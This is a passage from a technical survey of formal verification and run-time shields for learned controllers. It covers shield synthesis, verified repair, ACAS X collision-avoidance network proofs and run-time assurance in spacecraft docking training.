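| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented all the failures. Even in the test with 93,703 interventions, it intervened in less than 2% of the five million decisions, though about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. The program alone would also be safe, but the network is kept because the program takes up to three and a half times as long to settle. Finding the programs and invariants took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes.

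The search does not always scale. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) ran the same tool on 20 linear systems, and it found no verified controller for 13 of them within an hour. Their own method starts from standard linear controllers and switches between them at fixed times. It handled systems with up to 896 variables, the largest made of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model. The proofs cover only linear models and runs of 500 or 1,000 steps.

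Outside the set of starting states, their shield accepts the network's action only if the resulting state differs from the one the linear controller would have produced by no more than the verified disturbance bound. Real disturbances count toward the same bound, so they reduce how far the network can depart from the linear controller. For the pendulum, the bound is 0.015 per step. If real disturbances reach 0.010, the network can shift the next state by at most 0.005.

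### A new shield for a changed plant

Since the proof does not depend on how the network was trained, designers can keep the network when the plant changes and replace only the shield. Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limits from 90° to 30°, as a Segway might require. The old network broke the new limits 41 times in 1,000 runs. With a new shield, it never broke them, and the shield overrode only 414 of five million decisions.

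They then changed the plants themselves, using larger networks that had taken at least 1,500 seconds to train.

| Change | Failures without a new shield | Time to find the new shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on the cart 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Obstacle added for the self-driving car | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

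The new shields prevented these failures too, and finding one took between a sixth and two-fifths of the minimum training time. For the car, the shield intervened about 108 times per run because the network had never learned about the obstacle. Zhu and colleagues don't report how well the shielded networks performed after these changes, so the tests show that a shield can keep the old network safe, but not whether the network still works well enough to be worth using.

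In every test, the designers knew about the change and gave the tool the new equations. If the pendulum gained 0.3 kg without anyone noticing, the old shield would still use the old mass in its predictions. Unlike Fulton and Platzer's model update learning, the shield has no model monitor to detect the difference.

### Proving the shield again as the network improves

A fixed shield can hold the agent back, because its invariant reflects an early and perhaps overcautious program. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, therefore update the shield during training. In their method, Revel, a policy consists of a network f, a program g and an invariant φ for the program:

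`if every state in P#(s, f(s)) lies in φ, then f(s), else g(s)`

P# is a worst-case model, which returns all the states that could follow an action. Training starts with a hand-made safe program and repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** A network learns to imitate the current program, and the two form a joint policy.
2. **Update.** Ordinary gradient steps improve the network. The program and its invariant stay the same, so the joint policy remains safe.
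3. **Project.** The tool looks for a new program close to the improved policy. It divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula in each. Before each adjustment it proves a whole range of coefficients safe, and it keeps the formula within that range.

The verifier never has to analyse a network. Anderson and colleagues report that leading network verifiers could not verify a single network from their benchmarks in half an hour. As in Zhu and colleagues' work, the final proof is about the program and establishes that the network and program are safe together, but here it also covers every policy used in training. In the experiments, the proof covers only a fixed number of steps.

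Anderson and colleagues compared Revel with two other methods. The first was DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, which they trained with a penalty for violations. The second was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the average number of violations below a limit. The table shows violations per training run in five of the ten tasks, followed by the time Revel spent on its network and its shields.

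| Task | DDPG | CPO | Revel, network | Revel, shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 min | 3.6 h |
| Speed limit, noisy road, two dimensions | 107 | 0 | 16 min | 7.1 h |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| Racing around an obstacle | 4,956 | 22 | 73 min | 4.4 h |

They counted violations only for the two comparison methods, since the proof rules out violations for Revel. Revel roughly matched or beat DDPG in seven of the ten tasks and beat CPO in four. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield in four tasks, by a wide margin in two. In cruise control, the agent with the fixed shield slowed down earliest, while Revel closed the gap faster without crashing. Shield updates are slow. A run includes only five, and each one took about 85 minutes on the two-dimensional road.

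The guarantee requires P# to include everything the plant can do. Anderson and colleagues wrote P# by hand for each simulator, based on its physics. In cruise control, the simulator draws the lead vehicle's random acceleration from a truncated normal distribution, which sets a hard limit on it. Anyone applying the guarantee on a real road would have to justify such a limit.

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes a follow-up method, SPICE, that learns the model from data instead. In one example, a car moves at 0.9 with a speed limit of 1. An acceleration of a changes its speed by 0.1a per step, with an error of up to 0.01. If the network proposes a = 1, the speed could reach 1.01, so the shield lowers a to 0.9 and checks that a safe second step exists. But if the true error can be 0.03, the car may still reach 1.02. SPICE estimates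 the error bound from data, so the bound holds only with high probability. The first round of training has no shield because there are no data yet. SPICE still had some violations, but far fewer than methods that use only neural networks.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Another approach puts the verifier's result into the training objective. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute boxes that contain every state the system could reach and penalise the policy if these boxes overlap an obstacle, miss the goal or grow large. The size penalty matters because a fast verifier makes the boxes larger than necessary. For a wheeled robot, sample runs of a trained linear policy avoided both obstacles, but its boxes touched one, so the proof failed. A small network trained with the same method passed verification,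 as did one for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables.

Here the proof is about the network itself, so no shield is needed. The proof covers 24 steps for the robot and 20 for the quadrotor, from a small set of starting states, and the equations include no disturbance. In another test, the robot's box after 22 steps was an invariant, so the robot could never leave it. This box is about 5.5 units long and the goal is 1 unit wide, so the robot is proved to stay near the goal, but not to stay inside it. The penalties make a successful proof more likely but don't guarantee one, and nothing is proved until the final check passes.

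*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) also alternates between training and checking, and enlarges the region of starting states as the policy improves. It uses statistical model checking, which draws conclusions from sampled simulations, so it gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof for every state in the region.

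### Finding the decision that went wrong

A finished network that fails verification can be trained further on the failures and checked again, but this loop may never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the loop terminates for some simpler models but can fail to terminate in general. Whether it terminates for neural networks remains open. Controllers add another difficulty because their correctness depends on the network's interaction with the plant over time, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) emphasises, and the action just before a crash is often not the one that caused it.

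ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), searches backwards for the decision that has to change. Suppose the train that must stop by 100 m accelerates for one second at 60 m and then brakes at 2 m/s².

| Step | Position | Speed | Can another action still prevent the overrun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 m | 10 m/s | yes, braking |
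| 1 | 70.5 m | 11 m/s | no |
| 2 | 80.5 m | 9 m/s | no |
| 3 | 88.5 m | 7 m/s | no |
| 4 | 94.5 m | 5 m/s | no |
| 5 | 98.5 m | 3 m/s | no |
| 6 | 100.5 m | 1 m/s | too late |

The verifier reports step 5, because the train passes 100 m during the next second. ReachECO looks for a different action at step 5 that keeps the train safe for one step. It finds none, so it goes back to step 4 and looks for two safe steps, and so on. At step 0 it finds that braking gives six safe steps, and records that the controller must brake there.

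During the search, ReachECO can build a "losing set" of states from which no available action helps, so that later searches can stop as soon as they reach one. For the train, the losing set consists of all states outside the invariant. If the verifier had been given this set from the start, it would have rejected the acceleration at step 0 immediately.

The real verifier tracks boxes of states instead of single states. It returns the boxes from which the next step might be unsafe, and a repair must work for every state in them. The boxes are larger than the true sets of reachable states, so a reported failure may be a false alarm.

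### Changing a few cells

Kresse and colleagues use controllers that they can change in one place without affecting the rest. These differentiable weightless controllers learn by gradient descent but run as circuits of small lookup tables. Each controller divides the state space into finitely many cells and takes one action in each cell. In cruise control, a cell is about 2.5 m by 5 m/s. The circuit does no floating-point arithmetic, so the controller avoids the rounding differences that Szász and colleagues exploited.

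Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs, choosing actions close to the original ones where possible. If it finds none, ReachECO searches further back. A small added circuit corrects the output only in the changed cells, and the verifier then restarts from the first step that the change could affect.

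Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems:

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe for the stated number of steps, or forever if the verifier found an invariant.
- **Termination.** The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many cells and actions, and each repair rules out at least the controller that failed.
- **Completeness.** If some assignment of actions to cells would pass the verifier's checks, an exhaustive search finds a safe controller.

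They call exhaustive search "largely aspirational". In cruise control with gaps of up to 100 m, the search had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, there are up to 11¹¹ (about 285 billion) action sequences, so unless the losing set was known, they considered only full braking in that experiment. A weaker form of the completeness theorem covers such a restricted search.

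### Nine controllers

ReachECO certified every controller in the experiments, nine in all.

| Task | State variables | Certified | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, losing set known | 2 | 5 of 5 | 91 on average | 2 s |
| Cruise control, losing set unknown | 2 | the same 5 | 153 on average | 19 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 min |
| Car with two obstacles | 4 | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 s |

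The cruise control proofs hold for all time, and the others hold until the machine reaches its goal. Before repair, the five cruise controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs. Repair with the known losing set eliminated the crashes and raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, because each crash had carried a 2,000-point penalty. The docking controller with 3,309 changed cells has about 690 million cells.

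The car's controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible failure after three steps. The test runs almost never reached some of the repaired cells. The experiment can't show whether the tests missed a rare failure there or the verifier's boxes were too large.

For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained cruise controllers on the failures the verifier found until they passed. With the same type of controller, retraining took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of states. With ordinary networks, it took about half an hour and changed the action in 48%. ReachECO, given the same losing set, changed it in 8%. But these percentages count even tiny changes, and the average change across all states was 0.036 on a scale from −1 to 1 for both the ordinary networks and ReachECO. Another method, which fine-tunes the network without using the losing set, produced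 no controller that was safe in all tests.

The final proof covers the repaired circuit itself, so no shield has to run beside it. The proof relies on Kresse and colleagues' own verification code, not on a theorem prover, and the equations in all three tasks contain no disturbance. In cruise control, the leader keeps a constant speed and the follower can always change the relative speed at exactly 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Closing in at 20 m/s, the follower then needs a gap of 2 m to avoid a crash. If its brakes are 5% weaker, it needs 2.1 m, so a controller that was proved safe but lets the gap shrink to 2.05 m at that speed would crash. ReachECO changes the circuit as little as it can, and nothing in that goal favors a wider margin. The algorithm could handle a bounded disturbance, since it only requires boxes that contain every possible next state, but larger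 boxes would make more controllers fail the check and could require more repairs.

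## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving the network itself

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves learned controllers safe without a shield, as Kresse and colleagues do. A dL theorem about a control envelope provides the guarantee for unlimited time, and a network verifier only has to show that the network stays inside that envelope. The paper's largest test uses ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners that already had an envelope with a KeYmaera X proof.

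### A table computed in advance

The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must carry. It gives the pilot only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

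The designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, with estimated probabilities that each aircraft climbs, descends or turns. A near collision has a large negative reward and an alert has a small one, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupts them too often. They then used dynamic programming to fill a table with a score for every advisory in every listed state. This method calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between table entries and picks the advisory with the highest score.

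The designers supplied the probabilities themselves, so no agent learned by trial and error. The resulting policy is the best on average for their model, but it can still contain unsafe advisories if these are rare enough or reduce the number of alerts enough.

### When an advisory is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, wrote a separate model of an encounter and proved in KeYmaera X which advisories are safe in it. The aircraft with ACAS X is the ownship and the other is the intruder. Somewhat simplified, the first model is:

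```
Init:   L(r, h, v, w, u)
Ctrl:   (?true)  ∪  ((w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := *; ?L(r, h, v, w, u))
Plant:  a := *; {r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  w·v ≥ w·u  or  w·a ≥ g/4}
Safe:   |r| > 500 ft  or  |h| > 100 ft
```

Here r is the horizontal distance, c the closing speed, h the intruder's height above the ownship, and v the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder. An advisory consists of a target rate u and a direction w, which is +1 for "at least u" and −1 for "at most u". The controller can keep the current advisory or issue any new one that passes the test L. The pilot may fly in any way that reaches the target rate with an acceleration of at least g/4.

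Jeannin and colleagues define L using the pilot who complies as slowly as the model permits. For a climb advisory, this pilot's path is a parabola followed by a straight line, and every other permitted path lies on or above it. L requires the intruder to be more than 100 ft below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. An advisory that satisfies L is therefore safe however long the pilot follows it, so L still holds after any period of compliance and serves as the invariant.

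Suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude, and ACAS X advises a climb of 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. At g/4, the pilot reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 ft. The remaining 61 ft of the required 100 ft take another 2.4 seconds. The advisory passes L if the aircraft are more than about 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 ft horizontally. This first theorem assumes that the pilot reacts immediately. The longest delay in the ACAS X specification for a first advisory is five seconds. If the pilot flies level for that long before reacting, the same climb needs 10.6 seconds. A second theorem covers such delays and also allows for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way while waiting.

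L contains quantifiers over all future times, which suits the proof but makes L hard to evaluate for a given state. Jeannin and colleagues therefore constructed an explicit version by hand and proved it equivalent to L. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair to show how a proved refinement can transfer a safety proof from one formulation to the other. The model also assumes that the intruder never changes its vertical speed and that neither aircraft turns. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead lets the pilots of both aircraft decide independently.

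### Fifteen billion table entries outside the envelope

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compared each of the table's 648,591,384,375 entries with the safe regions. An entry counted as a counterexample if its advisory failed the test and another available advisory would have passed.

| Pilot's reaction | Counterexamples | Share of all entries |
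|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15,639,730,729 | 2.4% |
| After 3 seconds | 15,160,434,734 | 2.3% |

The other 97.6% or 97.7% are not all safe, because they include states in which no advisory passes. The 2016 paper counts between 10.4 and 13.5 billion such states, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. It also repeats this comparison for only the roughly 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, and finds 14.8 to 15.5 billion counterexamples, or about 8%.

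In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft/s. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min, while the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. If neither aircraft changes its vertical speed, the ownship will be about 560 ft above the intruder when they pass 20 seconds later. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off 68 ft above the starting altitude, and the intruder passes about 32 ft overhead. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

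Many counterexamples are less serious, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues proved a more lenient condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near collision. For each of 16 combinations of delay and acceleration, between 32 million and 899 million entries failed this condition even though an alternative advisory would have passed. In one such entry, the intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and descending faster, and the table advises the ownship to maintain its descent. Even the strongest descent ACAS X can order later is too slow to prevent a near collision, but a climb would have worked.

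Checking the entries took eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. The check assumes perfect sensors and covers only the table's grid points. Between grid points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

### From the table to networks

The unmanned variant, ACAS Xu, has a table too large for current avionics hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes networks trained to approximate the table, which performed as well as it did in simulations. Julian and colleagues trained networks for the vertical system in the same way, and Teuber and colleagues verify those networks. This is supervised compression of an optimised policy rather than reinforcement learning, because the network learns from the table's scores and never acts in an environment during training.

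Verification works the same way however the network's weights were produced. Teuber and colleagues apply the same method to a cruise controller and an airship controller that they did train by reinforcement learning.

### Carrying the proof over to the network

Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a proved theorem `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`, its invariant Inv and the controller monitor CM that ModelPlex derives. It then asks a verifier one question about the network g:

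`Is there a state in which Inv is true, but g's output makes CM false?`

Theorem 2 says that if a sound verifier answers no, then

`Init → [(Net_g; Plant)*] Safe`

is valid, where Net_g is a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network. Such a program can be written as `a⁺ := *; ?(a⁺ = g(x)); a := a⁺`, which picks any output and abandons the run unless it is the network's. Teuber and colleagues prove that an equivalent program exists for every feed-forward network with common activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

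The proof uses the same induction over control cycles as Fulton and Platzer's proof for justified speculative control. In their method, the monitor rejects bad actions during operation, whereas VerSAILLE proves beforehand that the network never outputs one.

The verifier doesn't have to analyse any motion, because the dL proof already covers the differential equations. It only has to check the network inside the invariant, since no run that starts in Init leaves it.

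### The question for a cruise controller

In the cruise control example, p is the gap to the car ahead and v is the gap's rate of change, which is negative when the gap is shrinking. The car ahead keeps a constant speed. The network receives p and v and outputs a relative acceleration a between −B and B, where a = B is full braking. The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the acceleration, so this version uses one convention.

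```
Inv:  p > 0  and  2Bp ≥ v²
CM:   a = B
      or  ( p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)
            and  (aT < −v  or  v > 0  or  v² < 2ap) )
```

The first line after "or" is the familiar test of whether full braking from the next cycle on would still prevent a collision. The last line covers a follower that stops closing in before the cycle ends, so the gap is smallest partway through the cycle.

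Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and T = 0.1. With a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 25 m/s (v = −25), full braking needs 625/200, or about 3.1 m, so the invariant holds. If the network outputs a = 0, the gap shrinks to 2.5 m in the next cycle while the stopping distance stays at 3.1 m, so CM is false. To satisfy CM in this state, the network has to output at least about 21.6. A shield would do this calculation for one state at a time as the car drives, but the verifier has to check every gap up to 100 m and every v between −200 and 200 m/s.

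Teuber and colleagues trained two networks with PPO, one with 128 ReLU units and one with 256. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and a simulated run crashed because of a bad decision near the state just described. They then trained this network further, starting about 13% of runs in the regions where the verifier had found counterexamples. After two rounds, the network was safe except for gaps of up to 0.08 m with v between −2 and 0.1 m/s, where an emergency brake can take over. The verifier confirmed this in 124 seconds.

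Tools that simulate the network and the car together, using sets of states instead of individual states, did much worse. Teuber and colleagues tested four of them on 0.009% of the same states. One proved safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control cycle, after 711 seconds of computation, and the other three proved nothing. These tools approximate the sets of states the car can reach, and the approximation errors matter most near the edge of the invariant, where even a small error can make a safe action look unsafe.

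The guarantee for unlimited time can be conditional. The network is trained only for a certain range of inputs, so VerSAILLE can add a test to the model that abandons a run when it leaves that range, and the theorem does not cover what happens afterwards. Suppose the car drops back to 110 m and the network, outside its verified range, closes in at 150 m/s. At a braking rate of 100 m/s², the car re-enters the range needing 112.5 m to stop, which is more than the distance left, so no verified decision can prevent a collision. These speeds are unrealistic, but so is the braking rate. To rule out such cases, the designers must either have another controller take over at the edge of the range or show that the car never reaches it.

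### Mosaic: many linear questions instead of one nonlinear one

Most network verifiers handle only linear conditions, and they accept only one region of inputs and a list of forbidden outputs. The cruise control question contains squares and nested combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues built Mosaic, the method behind NCubeV, to turn such a question into many that ordinary verifiers can check.

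A linear approximation of the invariant can produce irrelevant counterexamples. For B = 100, the invariant requires a gap of at least s²/200 at a closing speed of s. A crude linear approximation requires a gap of at least 0 for speeds below 50 and at least 12.5 for speeds from 50 to 100. Every state in the invariant satisfies this approximation, so a verifier that checks all states satisfying it misses no counterexample. But a gap of 15 at a speed of 60 also satisfies it, although the invariant requires at least 18. If the network makes a bad choice in that state, the verifier reports a counterexample that doesn't matter, because the state is outside the invariant.

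Mosaic proceeds as follows:

1. It adds linear upper and lower approximations for every nonlinear condition and keeps the original conditions for later.
2. It divides the inputs into regions with flat sides that do not overlap. For each region, it collects all combinations of outputs that would be unsafe.
3. An ordinary verifier searches each region and lists every part of it in which the network might produce an unsafe output.
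4. A solver for polynomial arithmetic checks each of these parts against the original conditions and discards the false alarms.

The second step saves most of the work. Expanding the largest ACAS X question into all its cases could produce 39 trillion combinations, many of which would make the verifier re-analyse the same inputs. Mosaic produced about 19,000 questions instead.

The fourth step is feasible because a ReLU network reduces to a single linear formula once it is known which units are active. Each part found in the third step has one fixed pattern of active units, so the solver handles a short formula with as many variables as the network has inputs, instead of hundreds of units. General-purpose solvers given the entire cruise control network stopped without an answer, ran out of memory or were still running after 12 hours.

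Theorem 3 states that Mosaic reports a network as unsafe exactly when a real counterexample exists within the given range. Mosaic is therefore complete as well as sound, so if the network satisfies the condition, Mosaic will eventually prove it. In the worst case, this takes time exponential in the number of ReLU units.

### Eight networks, two proofs

The vertical ACAS X controller has a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units and chooses among nine advisories, including "clear of conflict", meaning the pilot need not act. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of these networks for an intruder in level flight, using the envelope and invariant from Jeannin and colleagues' first theorem.

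| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
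| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

For "do not climb", the linear approximations alone produced false alarms, so the proof needed the exact check in the fourth step. For the six unsafe networks, the regions cover all the inputs that violate the condition. The number of regions doesn't measure how likely an aircraft is to enter one, because regions differ in size and some states are rare in real traffic.

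In one counterexample, the pilot is already following an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. Suppose, for illustration, that the ownship is 50 ft above a level intruder and climbing at 25 ft/s, six seconds before the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. If it keeps climbing, it will be 200 ft above the intruder by then. If the pilot instead follows the new advisory, accelerating downward at g/3, the ownship is back at its original height after 4.7 seconds and descending at 25 ft/s. By the sixth second, it is only about 17 ft above the intruder. Since every counterexample starts inside the invariant, keeping the old advisory would always have been safe in the model.

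Some of the counterexamples may still be harmless because a later advisory could correct the bad one, as Jeannin and colleagues found in the table. Teuber and colleagues require each advisory to be safe if the pilot follows it forever. Their analysis also doesn't determine whether an error was already in the table or arose when the network was trained to imitate it.

The word "safe" in the first two rows needs several qualifications:

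- The analysis ignores "clear of conflict", both as an output and as a previous advisory. It therefore doesn't show that the networks speak up when they should, and it doesn't cover the first alert of an encounter.
- The first theorem assumes an immediate reaction. In the earlier climb example, this made the difference between 5.6 and 10.6 seconds.
- The inputs cover 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision, so advice in the last six seconds is unverified.
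- If the network for "do not climb" advises a climb, one of the unsafe networks makes the next decision. The two proofs therefore don't combine into a proof for a whole encounter.

The results also depend on the intruder flying level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks in the first rows. After a "do not climb" advisory, the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min that led to a near collision, and after "do not descend", it advised a descent with the same result. In both examples, the advised rate is taken as relative to the intruder's vertical speed. Relative and absolute rates are the same when the intruder flies level, so the table above doesn't depend on this interpretation.

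### An airship that never crashed in testing

The ACAS X networks came from a table, but the airship controller was trained by reinforcement learning to steer around obstacles in wind with random turbulence. After 1.4 million training steps with PPO, it flew 30,000 test steps without a crash, and Teuber and colleagues expected it to be safe or nearly so.

They had adapted an existing dL proof for this problem, which allows the turbulence to take any value within its limits at any time. When they checked the controller against this proof, its actions were potentially unsafe in large parts of its input space. The simulator had drawn the turbulence uniformly at random, so the harmful sequences almost never occurred. For example, if a crash required ten gusts in a row from the worst tenth of the range, the chance that any given ten gusts would cause one would be one in ten billion, and 30,000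 test steps would be very unlikely to include such a sequence.

The analysis took 4.1 hours. The solver had four seconds for each suspected region and confirmed that 72 contain real counterexamples. Because of this time limit, the full list of suspected regions may include false alarms, but it misses no counterexamples. The 72 confirmed regions are enough to show that the controller does not satisfy the envelope.

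Whether such a controller is acceptable depends on the wind. If gusts were independent and uniform, the risk could be tiny, and a probabilistic shield might allow the controller to fly. But real gusts are often correlated, so long runs of bad gusts are much more likely than in the simulator.

### How large a network can be

The largest networks in the 2024 study, those for ACAS X, have 270 ReLU units. Teuber and colleagues compare this with about 30 units in similar work on safety over unlimited time and 100 in work on other properties that must hold for all inputs. The highway networks that Prebet and colleagues analysed with NCubeV in 2025 had only 32 neurons. Some verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of units, but they check only whether small changes to one given input alter the output, which covers a tiny part of the input space.

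Even a small network can be hard to verify with cruder methods. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* concerns a network trained by reinforcement learning, with two hidden layers of 16 units. The method divides the states into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 are critical, meaning that the network's choice there determines whether a collision can follow. A solver verified only 21,400 of the critical cubes, or about 12%. Because the method uses constant bounds within each cube, a cube that fails verification isn't necessarily unsafe.

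### What the proof adds to a shield

The same controller monitor could run on board as a shield, the approach Feng and colleagues chose for their simplified ACAS X task. A shield would work immediately for all eight ACAS X networks, including the six unsafe ones, and would not limit their size. Proving a network safe without a shield takes hours and may fail, and the verifier must be run again after any further training, although the dL proof can stay the same.

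In return, a verified network never needs correcting within its verified range. A shield that often intervenes replaces the learned behaviour with the fallback, so performance measured in training may be a poor guide to performance in service. Verification also lets engineers find a network's faults before they install it, including faults that no test run has triggered.

The two methods can also be combined. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* proposes using the counterexample regions from a failed proof together with run-time monitors, so that the system blocks unsafe actions where the network is known to make them. The retrained cruise controller would need guarding only at gaps of up to 0.08 m.

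Neither method protects against a wrong model. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, as with the train on wet rails, a shield can accept an action that makes a collision unavoidable, and a verifier can accept a network that chooses such actions. The same can happen if the car ahead brakes, because the cruise control model assumes that car keeps a constant speed.

Run-time monitors can detect some of these deviations. VerSAILLE removes the need to check the network's actions, but it doesn't check the plant, so a verified network still needs the model monitor to detect when the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the onboard computer rounds them.

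## Spacecraft docking: a safety filter in training and a certificate afterwards

Instead of verifying a trained network, one could train the agent behind a shield and remove the shield once the agent has learned to stay within its limits, which would take less work. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works by training 880 agents, 800 of them to dock a spacecraft, and evaluating each one with its shield on and off.

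### The docking task

The agent flies a small spacecraft, the deputy, towards another one, the chief, which circles the Earth about once every 102 minutes. Positions x and y are relative to the chief. The motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for two spacecraft that are close together:

```
x″ = 2n·y′ + 3n²·x + Fx/m
y″ = −2n·x′ + Fy/m
Speed limit:  √(x′² + y′²)  ≤  0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²)
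n = 0.001027 rad/s,  m = 12 kg,  Fx and Fy between −1 and 1 N
```

Full thrust along one axis accelerates the deputy at 0.083 m/s². The orbital terms add only about 0.001 m/s² at a distance of 100 m, so the deputy is easy to steer. The speed limit makes the task harder, because it falls from 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

In Hamilton and colleagues' version, the deputy starts at rest 100 to 150 m away and docks by coming within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The speed limit at 20 m is slightly above 0.2 m/s, so an agent can obey it and still crash.

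### Switching the shield off

Aerospace engineers call a shield "run-time assurance". Hamilton and colleagues compared four kinds, which combine two ways of checking an action with two ways of correcting it. An explicit shield uses a formula for the set of safe states, while an implicit one simulates the fallback controller to see whether it could still keep the spacecraft safe. Either kind can be a simplex shield, which switches to the fallback controller when it rejects an action, or an active set-invariance filter, which makes the smallest change to the agent's command that keeps the spacecraft safe.

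The table shows the two-dimensional task with an implicit simplex shield and agents trained with PPO. Each row averages ten agents, each tested 100 times.

| Training | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Steps over the speed limit, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 73% | 27% | 144 of 321 |
| No shield, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 1 of 697 |
| Shield | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
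| Shield, penalty when it intervenes | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| Shield, agent learns from the corrected action | 2% | 0% | 90 of 133 |

The agent in the third row had learned to fly too fast and rely on the shield to slow it down. Without the shield, it broke the speed limit in 84% of its steps. The best agents trained without a shield, with only a penalty for speeding.

Shielded training gave better results in other set-ups. Agents trained with an explicit simplex shield and a penalty docked in 89% of runs after the shield was removed (93% in three dimensions) and exceeded the limit in about one step per run. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to rely on a shield, that which ones do depends partly on the random seed, and that a penalty makes this reliance less likely.

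They identify dependence by a drop in reward and docking rate when the shield is removed. The docking rate alone can be misleading because it doesn't show whether the agents dock safely. Agents trained behind the explicit simplex shield without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the shield and 83% without it, but without it they exceeded the speed limit in 155 of 230 steps. Even the safest group of PPO agents in the docking tasks averaged 0.88 violations per run without a shield.

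The scores also suggest that some of the shields failed to enforce the speed limit. An agent loses at least 0.1 points for each step in which it speeds, and the rest of its score can't fall below about −4 in a run. The unpenalised agents averaged −22.5 with the explicit simplex shield on, so they must have sped in many steps. This may be one reason why agents trained with that shield and a penalty did so well, if they also lost points for speeding during training. The penalty for an intervention is only 0.001 points. Behind the implicit shield in the table, the penalised agents triggered 108 interventions per run and so lost about 0.11 points, while docking adds 1 point.

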